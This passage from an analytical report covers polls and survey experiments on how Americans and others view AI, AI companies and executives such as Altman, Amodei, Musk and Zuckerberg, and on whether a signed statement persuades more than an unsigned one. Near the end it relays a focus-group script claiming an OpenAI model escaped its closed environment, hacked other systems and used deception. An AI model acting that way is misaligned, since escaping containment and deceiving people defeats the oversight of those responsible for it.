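| Musk | 36 | 56 | 8 | 39 |
| Altman | 13 | 22 | 65 | 37 |
| Zuckerberg | 27 | 53 | 20 | 34 |
| Amodei | 6 | 12 | 83 | 33 |

Amodei's net favourability (−6) is much better than Zuckerberg's (−26) mainly because, as with Thiel, fewer people know him. Among people who have an opinion of each man, about a third like him. Amodei's share is only a rough figure. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people, as it did in June, fewer than 200 had a view of him, so the margin of error is around seven points.

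The similar scores are surprising because the four men have behaved differently. Amodei warns about his own product, Zuckerberg promises everyone a personal superintelligence, and Musk has worked in a presidential administration. Perhaps most people judge them as rich technology executives and pay little attention to what each one says. But Musk's score is an average of two extremes, with a net favourability of +31 among Republicans. The few people who know of Amodei are probably not typical of the country.

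Navigator reports that 65 percent were unfamiliar with Altman, more than twice the 31 percent in Verasight's April survey. Much of the gap probably comes from how the responses were grouped, because Altman was often in the news that summer and is unlikely to have become less well known. Navigator's results list everyone without a favourable or unfavourable view of him as unfamiliar. Verasight's neutral and unfamiliar groups together make up 55 percent, which is much closer to Navigator's figure.

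### Confidence in the companies

Pew Research Center has twice asked Americans how much confidence they have in American companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and in the government to regulate AI use effectively. The results, from its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), are percentages of all adults.

| Confidence | Companies, August 2024 | Companies, February 2026 | Government, August 2024 | Government, February 2026 |
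|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Some | 24 | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| Not too much | 39 | 38 | 41 | 41 |
| None | 20 | 21 | 21 | 26 |
| Not sure | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

In both years, 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies. In the 18 months between the surveys, Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg published their essays about abundance, and Amodei forecast the loss of half of entry-level office jobs. These statements had no visible effect on the overall figure, though they could have raised some people's confidence and lowered others' by equal amounts.

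The share of people with doubts about the government rose from 62 to 67 percent, entirely because more people had no confidence at all. Party loyalty is part of the reason. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes how Democrats became more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and a Pew survey that March found that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Many people asked about "the government" apparently think of whoever is running it.

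Since 59 percent doubted companies and 67 percent doubted the government, at least 26 percent must have doubted both, and the true share is probably much larger. These people can want strict rules for AI companies without trusting anyone to write them. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, found similar distrust of the political parties in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

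Since 2020, Gallup has asked Americans by telephone how much confidence they have in "large technology companies", a broader category than AI companies. The share answering "a great deal" or "quite a lot" fell from 32 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022, and stayed at 26 or 27 percent in 2023 and 2024. It then dropped to 24 percent in 2025 and 20 percent in June 2026, according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026).

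ChatGPT appeared during the flat stretch, so it did not immediately damage confidence in the industry. The seven-point fall since 2024 is larger than sampling error can easily explain, and among the 17 institutions on Gallup's list, confidence fell further only for the medical system. Americans still had slightly more confidence in large technology companies than in big business or newspapers (17 percent each), and over twice as much as in Congress (9 percent).

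Young adults had the least confidence in large technology companies. Fifty-six percent of people aged 18 to 34 had "very little" confidence, compared with 27 percent of those aged 55 and over. Women were also less confident than men, with 12 percent of women and 26 percent of men in the top two categories. These groups are small in a survey of 1,001 people, but both gaps are too wide to be sampling error.

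Bentley University and Gallup also ask Americans each year, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that trust rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then slipped to 27 percent. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30 to 20 percent in one year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) adds that they were the most distrustful age group.

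The question covers every business that uses AI, including a supermarket that sorts job applications with it. A young person who suspects that software rejected most of their 50 job applications has a reason to answer "not at all", even if they have never thought about OpenAI. Trust also rose from year to year until 2025, which makes it hard to describe the whole period as one long decline.

Some of the hostility is about power. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026, about seven in ten Americans said social media companies had too much power in politics, and 55% said the same of news outlets. People can hold this view of a company they consider competent and even honest, because they object to anyone deciding so much for others.

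### What changed when the same people answered twice

Most polls use a new sample each time, so a change in results may come partly from who happened to answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania reduced this problem by interviewing largely the same people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. About 1,300 adults took part in each round, and 1,241 took part in both. The center did not ask about trust in AI companies or their leaders, but its results show which attitudes towards AI were changing that year.

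The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that general opinion hardly changed between the first and second survey rounds. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42 to 39 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent, also too small a change to be sure of.

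Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. The rise was just as large among people interviewed both times, so a different mix of respondents can't explain it. People can turn against a data centre that might affect their electricity bill without changing their general view of AI. This was the largest change of the year, and an executive who followed only the general questions about AI would have missed it.

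The survey also found that people's expectations of AI depended on how it would be used. Fifty-seven percent expected it to help medical research, and 16 percent expected harm. For personal privacy and data security, 6 percent expected improvement and 69 percent expected harm. Medical research, where Altman and Amodei promise cures, was the only one of the 13 subjects on which most Americans already expected AI to help.

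### Concern about AI since 2021

Pew has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned. The figures are from McClain and Park and the dates from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Survey | All adults | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
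|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the rise happened between mid-December 2022 and the beginning of August 2023. The best-known essays cannot have caused it, because the first of them, Altman's "The Intelligence Age", came out more than a year later. Altman's Senate testimony and the statement on extinction risk did fall within that period. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey, so millions of people were also trying a capable chatbot for the first time and reading about it almost daily. The Pew surveys cannot show how much of the rise was due to the warnings and how much was due to ChatGPT.

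The national level of concern held steady after 2023 only because age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The oldest group was 19 points more concerned than the youngest in 2023, but the gap had shrunk to four points by 2026. The share of adults under 30 who were more excited than concerned also fell, from 25 percent in 2021 to 11 percent in 2026.

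Bentley and Gallup found the same pattern with a different question. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. This is the best-supported change of opinion in the recent polls, because two pollsters using different questions and samples are unlikely to make the same mistake. Its cause is uncertain, as is the cause of young adults' growing fear of job losses.

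Pew's newest survey, of 5,273 adults in October 2026, found that Americans' views of AI became more negative that year (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*). More people worried that AI was moving too fast, and young adults drove a rise in concern about its effects on the environment and schools. Pew's general question seems to have missed some of this change because it has only three possible answers. Someone who was already "more concerned than excited" in 2023 may have become far more worried since then and still give the same answer.

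Pew and AP-NORC both found that most American adults think AI is advancing too quickly. The share was 63 percent in Pew's February 2026 poll and 64 percent in AP-NORC's September poll, where 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans held that view. Just 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Anyone who promises to speed up AI is therefore promising something most Americans don't want, even if they might like the results.

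### Rising use

People kept adopting AI while they worried about it. In August 2024, 33 percent of adults told Pew they had ever used a chatbot, and in February 2026, 49 percent said they "ever use" one. Pew changed the wording between the two surveys, but the comparison probably understates the growth, because the older question also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up. The share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT was 18 percent in July 2023, and 44 percent said they used it in February 2026.

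Jeffrey Gottfried of Pew said of Americans and AI, "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it," in a statement quoted by The Next Web. Navigator found in October that about a third of people with an unfavourable view of AI used it.

Surveys differ on whether AI use is rising. Annenberg found that the share of people who used AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent between the spring and summer of 2026, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent. Summer holidays may explain some of this, since daily use fell most among adults under 30, many of whom are students. Navigator found that weekly use rose seven points, to 56 percent, between December 2025 and October 2026.

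Among adults who do not use chatbots, 45 percent told Pew that a major reason was that they did not trust them to give accurate information, 54 percent cited worries about their personal data, and 60 percent cited lack of interest. Annenberg's survey also found that users were more hopeful than non-users. Twenty-nine percent of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. This does not prove that using AI makes people more hopeful, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

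### Why some polls find far more support than others

NBC News found in March 2026 that 26 percent of registered voters had a positive view of AI and 46 percent a negative one. Angelo (2026) reports in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* that only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse net ratings in that poll. Seven months later, Navigator found 46 percent favourable and 45 percent unfavourable. The negative shares are almost identical, and the polls differ mainly in how many people gave neither answer, so the higher favourable share may not mean that the country changed its mind.

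The table arranges six questions from 2026 by the share of positive answers.

| Question | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | In between, unsure or no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited or more concerned (Pew, June) | 9 | 52 | 39 |
| More good or more harm (Bentley and Gallup) | 9 | 39 | 52 |
| Effect on society over 20 years (Pew, February) | 16 | 40 | 44 |
| Effect on the country over 10 years (Annenberg, summer) | 18 | 39 | 43 |
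| View of AI (NBC News, March) | 26 | 46 | 28 |
| View of AI (Navigator, October) | 46 | 45 | 9 |

Across the polls, the negative share varies by 13 points and the positive share by 37. Between a third and a half of Americans seem to have mixed feelings about AI. They choose an answer such as "equally concerned and excited" when a pollster offers one, but when they have to lean one way, more of them lean towards AI than against it. The choice of words also matters, because people can be favourable towards something without being excited about it.

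The share of people with a negative view is therefore a firmer finding than the share with a positive one. A company could cite Navigator's finding that nearly half the country likes AI, and a critic could cite Pew's finding that fewer than one in ten are more excited than concerned. Both would be accurate, because many people who like AI are not more excited than concerned about it.

Wording cannot explain changes within Navigator's own series. Net favourability rose by ten points in the month after its September 2026 poll, which had found 42 percent favourable and 51 percent unfavourable. With samples of about 1,000, chance alone could produce a change of about eight points. The rise was largest among Republicans (16 points) and older men (22 points), but both groups only returned to roughly where they had been in December 2025, so September may have been the unusual month. Several AI leaders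 called for slower development around then. A few weeks later, Trump held a summit with technology executives and argued that companies should regulate themselves. Republicans may have responded first to the warnings and then to the president, or the September sample may have contained too many people who disliked AI.

None of these questions mentions companies or executives, and most people may not be thinking of them when they answer. When Pew asked in February 2026 what kind of AI first came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent named robots or science fiction, and only 1 percent mentioned technology companies. A rise or fall in the popularity of AI is therefore poor evidence of whether people believe Altman.

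### Other countries

Americans are unusually wary of AI. The 2025 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index uses a survey of 32 countries that the polling company Ipsos conducted in the spring of 2024. In the United States, 39 percent of respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 83 percent in China, 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand. The figure was 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands. Across all the countries, 47 percent were confident that AI companies would protect their personal data, down from 50 percent the year before.

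Part of the gap comes from the samples. Ipsos interviews people online, and it warns that its respondents in countries such as China, Indonesia and Thailand are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. A software engineer in Jakarta, for example, is far more likely to answer the survey than a rice farmer, and has more to gain from AI.

Surveys with better samples still show large differences between countries. In 2025 Pew compared 25 countries, using telephone or face-to-face interviews in many of them. In both the United States and Italy, half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest share among the countries surveyed. The median across all 25 was 34 percent, and the share in South Korea was 16 percent. South Korea is about as rich as Italy, so national income cannot fully explain the differences.

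The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In emerging economies, 57 percent of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. People who have seen new technology arrive with better jobs and higher incomes have reason to expect the same again, whereas many Americans associate the last wave of technology with social media companies apologizing.

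Confidence in government may also contribute. In Pew's comparison, 89 percent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans and 22 percent of Greeks. People who expect the state to control a company have less need to trust the person who runs it. In China, people may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes, which would make trust look higher than it is.

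These surveys measured views on AI, data protection and governments. An Indonesian who welcomes AI may never have heard of Altman, so the high scores abroad do not show that people there would trust what he says.

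## What experiments show about the message and the messenger

Polls measure what people think of AI and of the executives who build it, but they cannot show whether anything an executive said changed those opinions. Suppose support for regulating AI is 50 percent the week before a chief executive gives a widely reported speech and 54 percent the week after. The speech may have caused the rise, but so may other news or a different mix of respondents, and most respondents probably never heard the speech. Comparing people who heard it with people who didn't does not solve the problem, because people who listen to a speech about AI already differ from the rest of the public.

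Randomised survey experiments avoid this problem. A computer randomly picks which respondents read a statement, and then everyone answers the same questions. If the groups are large, random assignment divides worried people, Republicans and daily ChatGPT users about evenly between them, and all the groups are exposed to the same week's news. If their answers differ by more than sampling error allows, the difference must come from the statement.

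### Three groups instead of two

A researcher needs at least three groups to separate the effect of a statement from the effect of its author's name. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | What it reads | Support for regulating AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 50 |
| Unsigned | A warning about AI with no author | 58 |
| Signed | The same warning, signed by an AI executive | 54 |

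The message effect is 58 − 50, or +8 points. The source effect is 54 − 58, or −4 points. The executive in this example produces a four-point gain overall, but an anonymous writer would have persuaded twice as many people. Without the unsigned group, the researcher would see only that gain and might conclude that the executive's name had helped.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. If half the sample were Republicans and half Democrats, a source effect of −4 could mean that the name added four points among Republicans and subtracted twelve among Democrats.

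Small source effects are hard to detect. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the gap between 58 and 54 percent is

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points,

so a four-point gap could be chance. For an 80 percent probability of detecting it, the researcher would need about 2,400 people per group. Many experiments are much smaller than that. When researchers report that the messenger made no difference, they may have shown only that he made no large difference.

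### Warnings about extinction and jobs

Critics of the 2023 statement on extinction risk often complained that such warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, and that this suits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

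The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, which is 6 or 7 percent of the scale's four-point range. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, the shift was smaller, at about 3 percent of the scale, and was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they had registered 69 predictions in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

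Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In their second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would have less impact, but this result did not replicate in the larger third experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. These findings answer the complaint about distraction for ordinary readers, but no experiment has tested editors or legislators, who might still be distracted because they have limited page space and hearing time.

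*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings about AI on several themes with 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers are campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously themselves, so they had little reason to want this result.

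Warnings about jobs can change what people want from government. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent. The researchers then told some of the workers the average estimate from an earlier survey of people in the same occupation. A bookkeeper who had guessed 10 percent might learn that other bookkeepers thought the risk was several times higher.

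The workers in Golin and Rauh's experiment who received the worst surprise, a figure at least 50 points above their own guess, wanted average income tax to be four points higher and universal basic income to be slightly more than twice as large (an increase of 77 log points). Bad news also made workers more likely to say they would join a union, but it had no significant effect on their plans to retrain or change occupation. Amodei had hoped that a warning would help people choose their careers, but these workers favored government support and unions instead. Students who have not yet chosen a career might react differently.

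Workers in that experiment each learned about their own occupation, whereas Amodei was talking about half of all entry-level office jobs. The difference may matter. Golin and Rauh cite an earlier experiment in which information about the whole economy did not change policy views, because people did not apply it to their own jobs.

Another team did change policy views with general statements. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But each statement also promised policies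 to match its outlook, so part of the effect may have come from the promises.

Longer texts can have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave about 1,700 Americans a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, and compared them with 1,330 who had read only a definition. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, education and other parts of life by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. Support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 points after the article about risks and did not fall after the one about benefits. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article to skip, so it still included impatient people, and the effect on a typical reader may well be smaller.

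In most of these experiments, bad news changed people's opinions more than good news did. A warning from an executive may therefore affect public opinion more than a promise of similar length, even before people consider who is speaking. Such warnings tend to increase support for taxes and regulation, which complicates the criticism that every warning is a sales pitch.

### Teneo's tests of arguments for AI

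In May 2026 the advisory firm Teneo published *Persuasion with Precision*, a report on the British debate about AI. Teneo sells communications advice, so it benefits if executives believe that the right argument can win over the public and that their own instincts are poor. Its experiment was nevertheless properly randomised. Of 2,004 British adults, a sixth read nothing, and the rest each read one of five unsigned arguments for AI, each about 150 words long. Everyone then said whether they supported increasing use of AI in the country.

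| Argument | Support for increasing use of AI (%) | Readers who found the argument believable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45 | not asked |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56 | 64 |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52 | 57 |
| AI will make Britain a global success story | 48 | 56 |
| AI can make us all better off | 46 | 43 |
| AI can be developed and used safely | 45 | 63 |

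Teneo concluded that only the argument about public services changed minds. People who read that argument mostly liked the idea of shorter waiting times and less paperwork in the National Health Service (NHS). With about 330 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly 7.6 points. The 11-point gain for the public services argument is well outside that margin, even after allowing for five comparisons. The seven-point gain for the argument about everyday life just misses significance, and the four-point difference between the two arguments could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the public services argument worked and that the everyday life argument may have worked too.

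The results for the other arguments are more relevant to the executives' essays. Readers found the claim that AI can make everyone better off, which resembles what Altman and Zuckerberg promise, the least believable of the five. Nearly two-thirds of readers believed that AI can be developed safely, but they were no more supportive of AI than people who had read nothing. Perhaps they already believed it, or perhaps the reminder of the risks cancelled out the reassurance. Either way, an audience may agree with what an executive says about AI without having been persuaded by it.

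Teneo also asked 502 British technology professionals to guess which of the five arguments would work best on the public. About one in five correctly chose public services, which is what random guessing would produce. When they had to pick the public's main worry from a list of six, about one in six chose correctly, again no better than chance. Teneo says senior people did worse. The respondents were not the chief executives of American AI companies, but the results suggest that people who work in technology can badly misjudge their audience.

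### When the speaker's name matters

None of the experiments discussed so far compared a signed statement with an unsigned one. Other experiments attributed the same information to different sources and found surprisingly small differences.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a short text that either praised AI's environmental benefits or criticised its energy use. Half of the readers saw the text attributed to a scientist and half to a journalist. The researchers measured expectations of AI's effect on the environment on a scale from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5, and the table shows how far each text moved people from that average.

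| Text | Attributed to a scientist | Attributed to a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message moved people by 20 to 30 points, while the choice of messenger moved them by two at most. Among the many other outcomes, including views on regulation and subsidies, the messenger affected only people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With so many outcomes, that one effect could be due to chance.

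Golin and Rauh also varied the source they gave for their figures. They told some workers that the estimate for their occupation came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and others that it came from people in jobs like theirs. The differences were small, but if anything, estimates attributed to people in similar jobs had more influence than those attributed to experts on how much redistribution workers wanted.

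Unlike all these sources, an AI executive has something to sell. Readers may treat a scientist and a journalist alike when they report the same facts about energy use, because neither has an obvious reason to mislead anyone. That tells us little about how the same readers would treat Altman.

Politicians are a better comparison, because listeners know them and suspect their motives. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) ran an experiment with more than 13,000 Republicans and Democrats around the 2020 presidential election. Participants heard part of a real speech on immigration by Barack Obama or Donald Trump, either in the president's own voice or read by an actor who did not identify the author. Both presidents had made remarks for and against immigrants, so the researchers could use one of each from both men. They measured the effect of the message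 from responses to the actor's version, and the effect of the source from the difference between responses to the two recordings.

The presidents' speeches moved beliefs by about 2 to 8 percent. In nearly all cases, most of this effect came from the words, and people responded almost as much when an actor read them. The speaker's identity added to the effect only when a president told his own supporters something they did not expect from him. Trump moved Republicans further than the actor did when he spoke in favour of immigrants, and Obama did the same with Democrats when he spoke against illegal immigration. In these cases, the speaker's identity accounted for 44 to 60 percent of the total effect.

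The researchers also played some participants an unrelated speech about pardoning a Thanksgiving turkey. It did not change anyone's views on immigration, so merely hearing a president's voice was not enough to change them.

Afrouzi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a name persuades when it is both surprising and reliable. In percentage points, the model implies that

source effect = (1 − p) × (a − b).

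Here p is the probability the listener assigns to this speaker having written the unsigned message, a is how strongly she would believe the claim if it came from him, and b is how strongly she would believe it if it came from anyone else. Suppose she reads an unsigned warning about AI and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the head of an AI company wrote it. If she would be 70 percent sure of the claim coming from him and 60 percent sure of it coming from someone else, learning that he wrote it raises her belief by 0.9 × 10, or nine points. If she had already thought it 80 percent likely that he wrote it, learning his name would add only two points. If she trusts him less than the other possible authors, a is smaller than b, and learning his name lowers her belief in the claim. A surprise (1 − p) of 0.8 and a trust gap (a − b) of −5 points would produce the −4 in the invented experiment.

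This may help explain why Altman impressed senators in 2023, when his request for regulation surprised them. By 2026, people who followed the subject were no longer surprised, because they had heard AI executives warn about AI for three years. On this model, an AI executive would now gain from signing the statement only by also saying something new, such as naming a product the company had decided not to release.

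But unexpected statements made the presidents more persuasive only among their own supporters, and most AI executives have few supporters. Musk, who is popular with Republicans, comes closest to a party leader. The experiment suggests that he could change Republicans' opinions with a statement they didn't expect from him, but it gives no reason to think Amodei could change anyone's opinion much by adding his name to a statement.

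### Chief executives who take sides

In 2015 Indiana passed a religious freedom law that critics said would let businesses discriminate against gay people. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, opposed such laws in a newspaper article. The management scholars Aaron Chatterji, who became OpenAI's chief economist in 2024, and Michael Toffel then tested whether a statement like Cook's could change opinions. In their experiment, described in an article reposted by Corporate Sustainability, a market research company asked nearly 3,400 Americans whether they supported the law. Some first read an unsigned statement of the critics' concern, and others read it attributed to Cook.

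The World Economic Forum's *What happened when Apple CEO Tim Cook stood up for gay rights?* (2016) reports that about half of the people who read no statement supported the law. Support was about ten points lower among people who first read that the law might allow discrimination, and attributing that statement to Cook made almost no difference. The researchers, Chatterji and Toffel, also found that hearing about Cook's stand made people more interested in buying Apple's products.

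Even with a source effect of zero, Cook's name could help his cause by bringing his views an audience. Newspapers printed them because he ran Apple, and an unknown person with the same opinion would have reached almost nobody. Survey experiments leave out this advantage because the researcher shows every message to participants. Similarly, even if Altman's signature on a blog post makes readers slightly more doubtful, it is also the reason they see the post.

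Cook was also speaking about a law that had little to do with selling phones, so readers had no need to wonder whether he would profit if they agreed with him. Readers can always wonder that about an AI executive who discusses AI. Cook's result therefore probably overstates how well a signed statement from Altman or Amodei would persuade them.

Executives' political activity can affect sales as well as opinions. *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* cites research that links executives' political statements to lost sales through boycotts, and other research on customers who share an executive's views. In 2025 four economists at Yale University compared monthly registrations of new Teslas in counties with many Democratic voters and counties with few as Musk became more involved in politics. They estimated that without his partisan activities Tesla would have sold 67 to 83 percent more cars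 in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025, or at least a million more. Sales of other companies' electric and hybrid cars rose by 17 to 22 percent as buyers went elsewhere.

The Tesla study is observational rather than experimental, so its estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else turned Democratic areas against Tesla in those years. The estimate would be too high if, for example, rival electric cars improved most for the kind of buyer who lives there. The study has the advantage of measuring purchases rather than survey answers. It shows that people will act on their dislike of an executive's politics and conduct, but it doesn't measure whether they believe what he says.

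### AI executives' own words

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see a real statement by an AI executive with or without the executive's name, though two projects come close.

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested a message that cited real executives. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial up or down to show their reaction as they followed a script. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

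For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of a recent incident. According to the script, an OpenAI model had escaped from its closed environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that the future dangers no longer seemed implausible.

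People may believe events and not executives, but this comparison can't establish that, because the firm did not assign people to the scripts at random, the second round came weeks later, and the new script differed in other ways. It acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber. An executive's warning and a frightening incident are also different messages, so even a perfect comparison between them would not isolate the effect of the source. Conservatives' reaction was lukewarm even though one of the three names was Musk's. Perhaps including Altman and Amodei made the message less appealing to them, or perhaps conservatives like Musk but don't take his word on this subject.

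Engagious also played its focus groups an optimistic script. Participants did not believe its claims about rapid progress in health, longevity, food production and the economy, and they did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* promises children a tutor in almost the same words, and Altman and Amodei make similar promises about health. Participants in Teneo's larger British experiment also found sweeping promises of abundance hard to believe.

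The other project is a Chinese experiment that names AI companies, though no executives, as a source. In April 2026, 635 adults each read an invented social media post about a risk of AI (Zhang, 2026, dataset for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The post was attributed to one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. With only about 106 people per source, the data can reveal large differences between companies and scientists but not small ones. The experiment also had no unsigned post for comparison.

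The message effects found in the other experiments probably apply fairly well to AI executives, because the warnings and promises tested resemble what these executives write. The source effects apply poorly. Scientists and journalists are more disinterested than the executives, presidents have far more followers, and Cook was not talking about his own product. An executive's name could plausibly weaken the effect of a promise, because readers expect promises from someone selling a product, and have little influence on the effect of a warning. This is a guess, but an experiment with a few thousand participants could test it.

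It is also unclear whether greater trust in the companies would change what people want from government. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a 2023 American survey, people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing or banning AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries that found no significant link between trust in technology firms and the belief that AI requires regulation. People may agree that AI needs some rules whatever they think of the companies, with trust affecting only how strict they want those rules to be. Both findings are correlational, so they cannot show what would happen if an executive won more trust.

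### From the survey to the real audience

All the experiments on AI described here measured opinions in the same sitting, usually minutes after people read the message. A shift of several points may disappear within a week. People may also guess what the researcher hopes to hear, which is easy when a text about the dangers of AI is followed by a question about regulating it.

Saying something in a survey also commits people to nothing. Battiston and colleagues offered respondents real petitions about AI on Change.org. Almost 43 percent said they intended to sign one, but only about 3 percent did. A message that shifts answers to a survey question by seven points might therefore have very little effect on signatures, phone calls to Congress or votes.

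Experiments also require participants to look at the message. Zhang's respondents had to view the post for 40 seconds, but in ordinary life most people would have scrolled past it. If a signed essay moved every reader by four points but only one adult in 50 read it, national opinion would shift by less than a tenth of a point, which no poll could detect. Headlines about the essay reach many more people, but they are a different message and may have a different effect.

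Other features of the experiments could make the effects look too small. By 2024, nearly everyone in a control group had already heard someone warn about AI. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one more warning, and the first few may have had a much larger effect. Repeated warnings could also have a cumulative effect over years, which a single reading cannot show.

Most experiments also show people a message without any reply to it, whereas in real life Amodei predicts mass unemployment and Huang contradicts him within days. Battiston and colleagues came closest to reproducing this by testing a statement that combined optimistic and pessimistic arguments. It raised demand for government intervention by 4.0 points. If both sides had counted equally, the effect should have been about two points, halfway between the +6.7 of the pessimistic statement and the −2.6 of the optimistic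 one. The pessimistic arguments seem to have had more influence, although chance could account for some of the difference. The combined statement also came from a single invented politician. Nobody has yet shown a sample of voters two real AI executives who disagree and asked which one they believe.

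## How politicians and voters received the industry's leaders in 2026

In 2024 Republicans and Democrats rated OpenAI's reputation almost equally, but by 2026 Republicans rated it 12 points higher. Politicians in both parties were by then citing AI executives' forecasts to argue for controlling the industry. Groups with money from AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the congressional elections that November. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters opposed data centres in nearly every local vote on the issue.

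### How the parties came to differ

The ratings come from the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual reputation ranking. The Harris Poll first asks a national sample which companies have the best and worst reputations, and lists the 100 that people name most often. In February and March 2026, another 18,523 Americans each rated two companies they knew on six dimensions of reputation. Harris combined the answers from about 325 people into a single score for each company.

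Axios reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and Musk's social network, X. Anthropic's gap was one point. It ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th.

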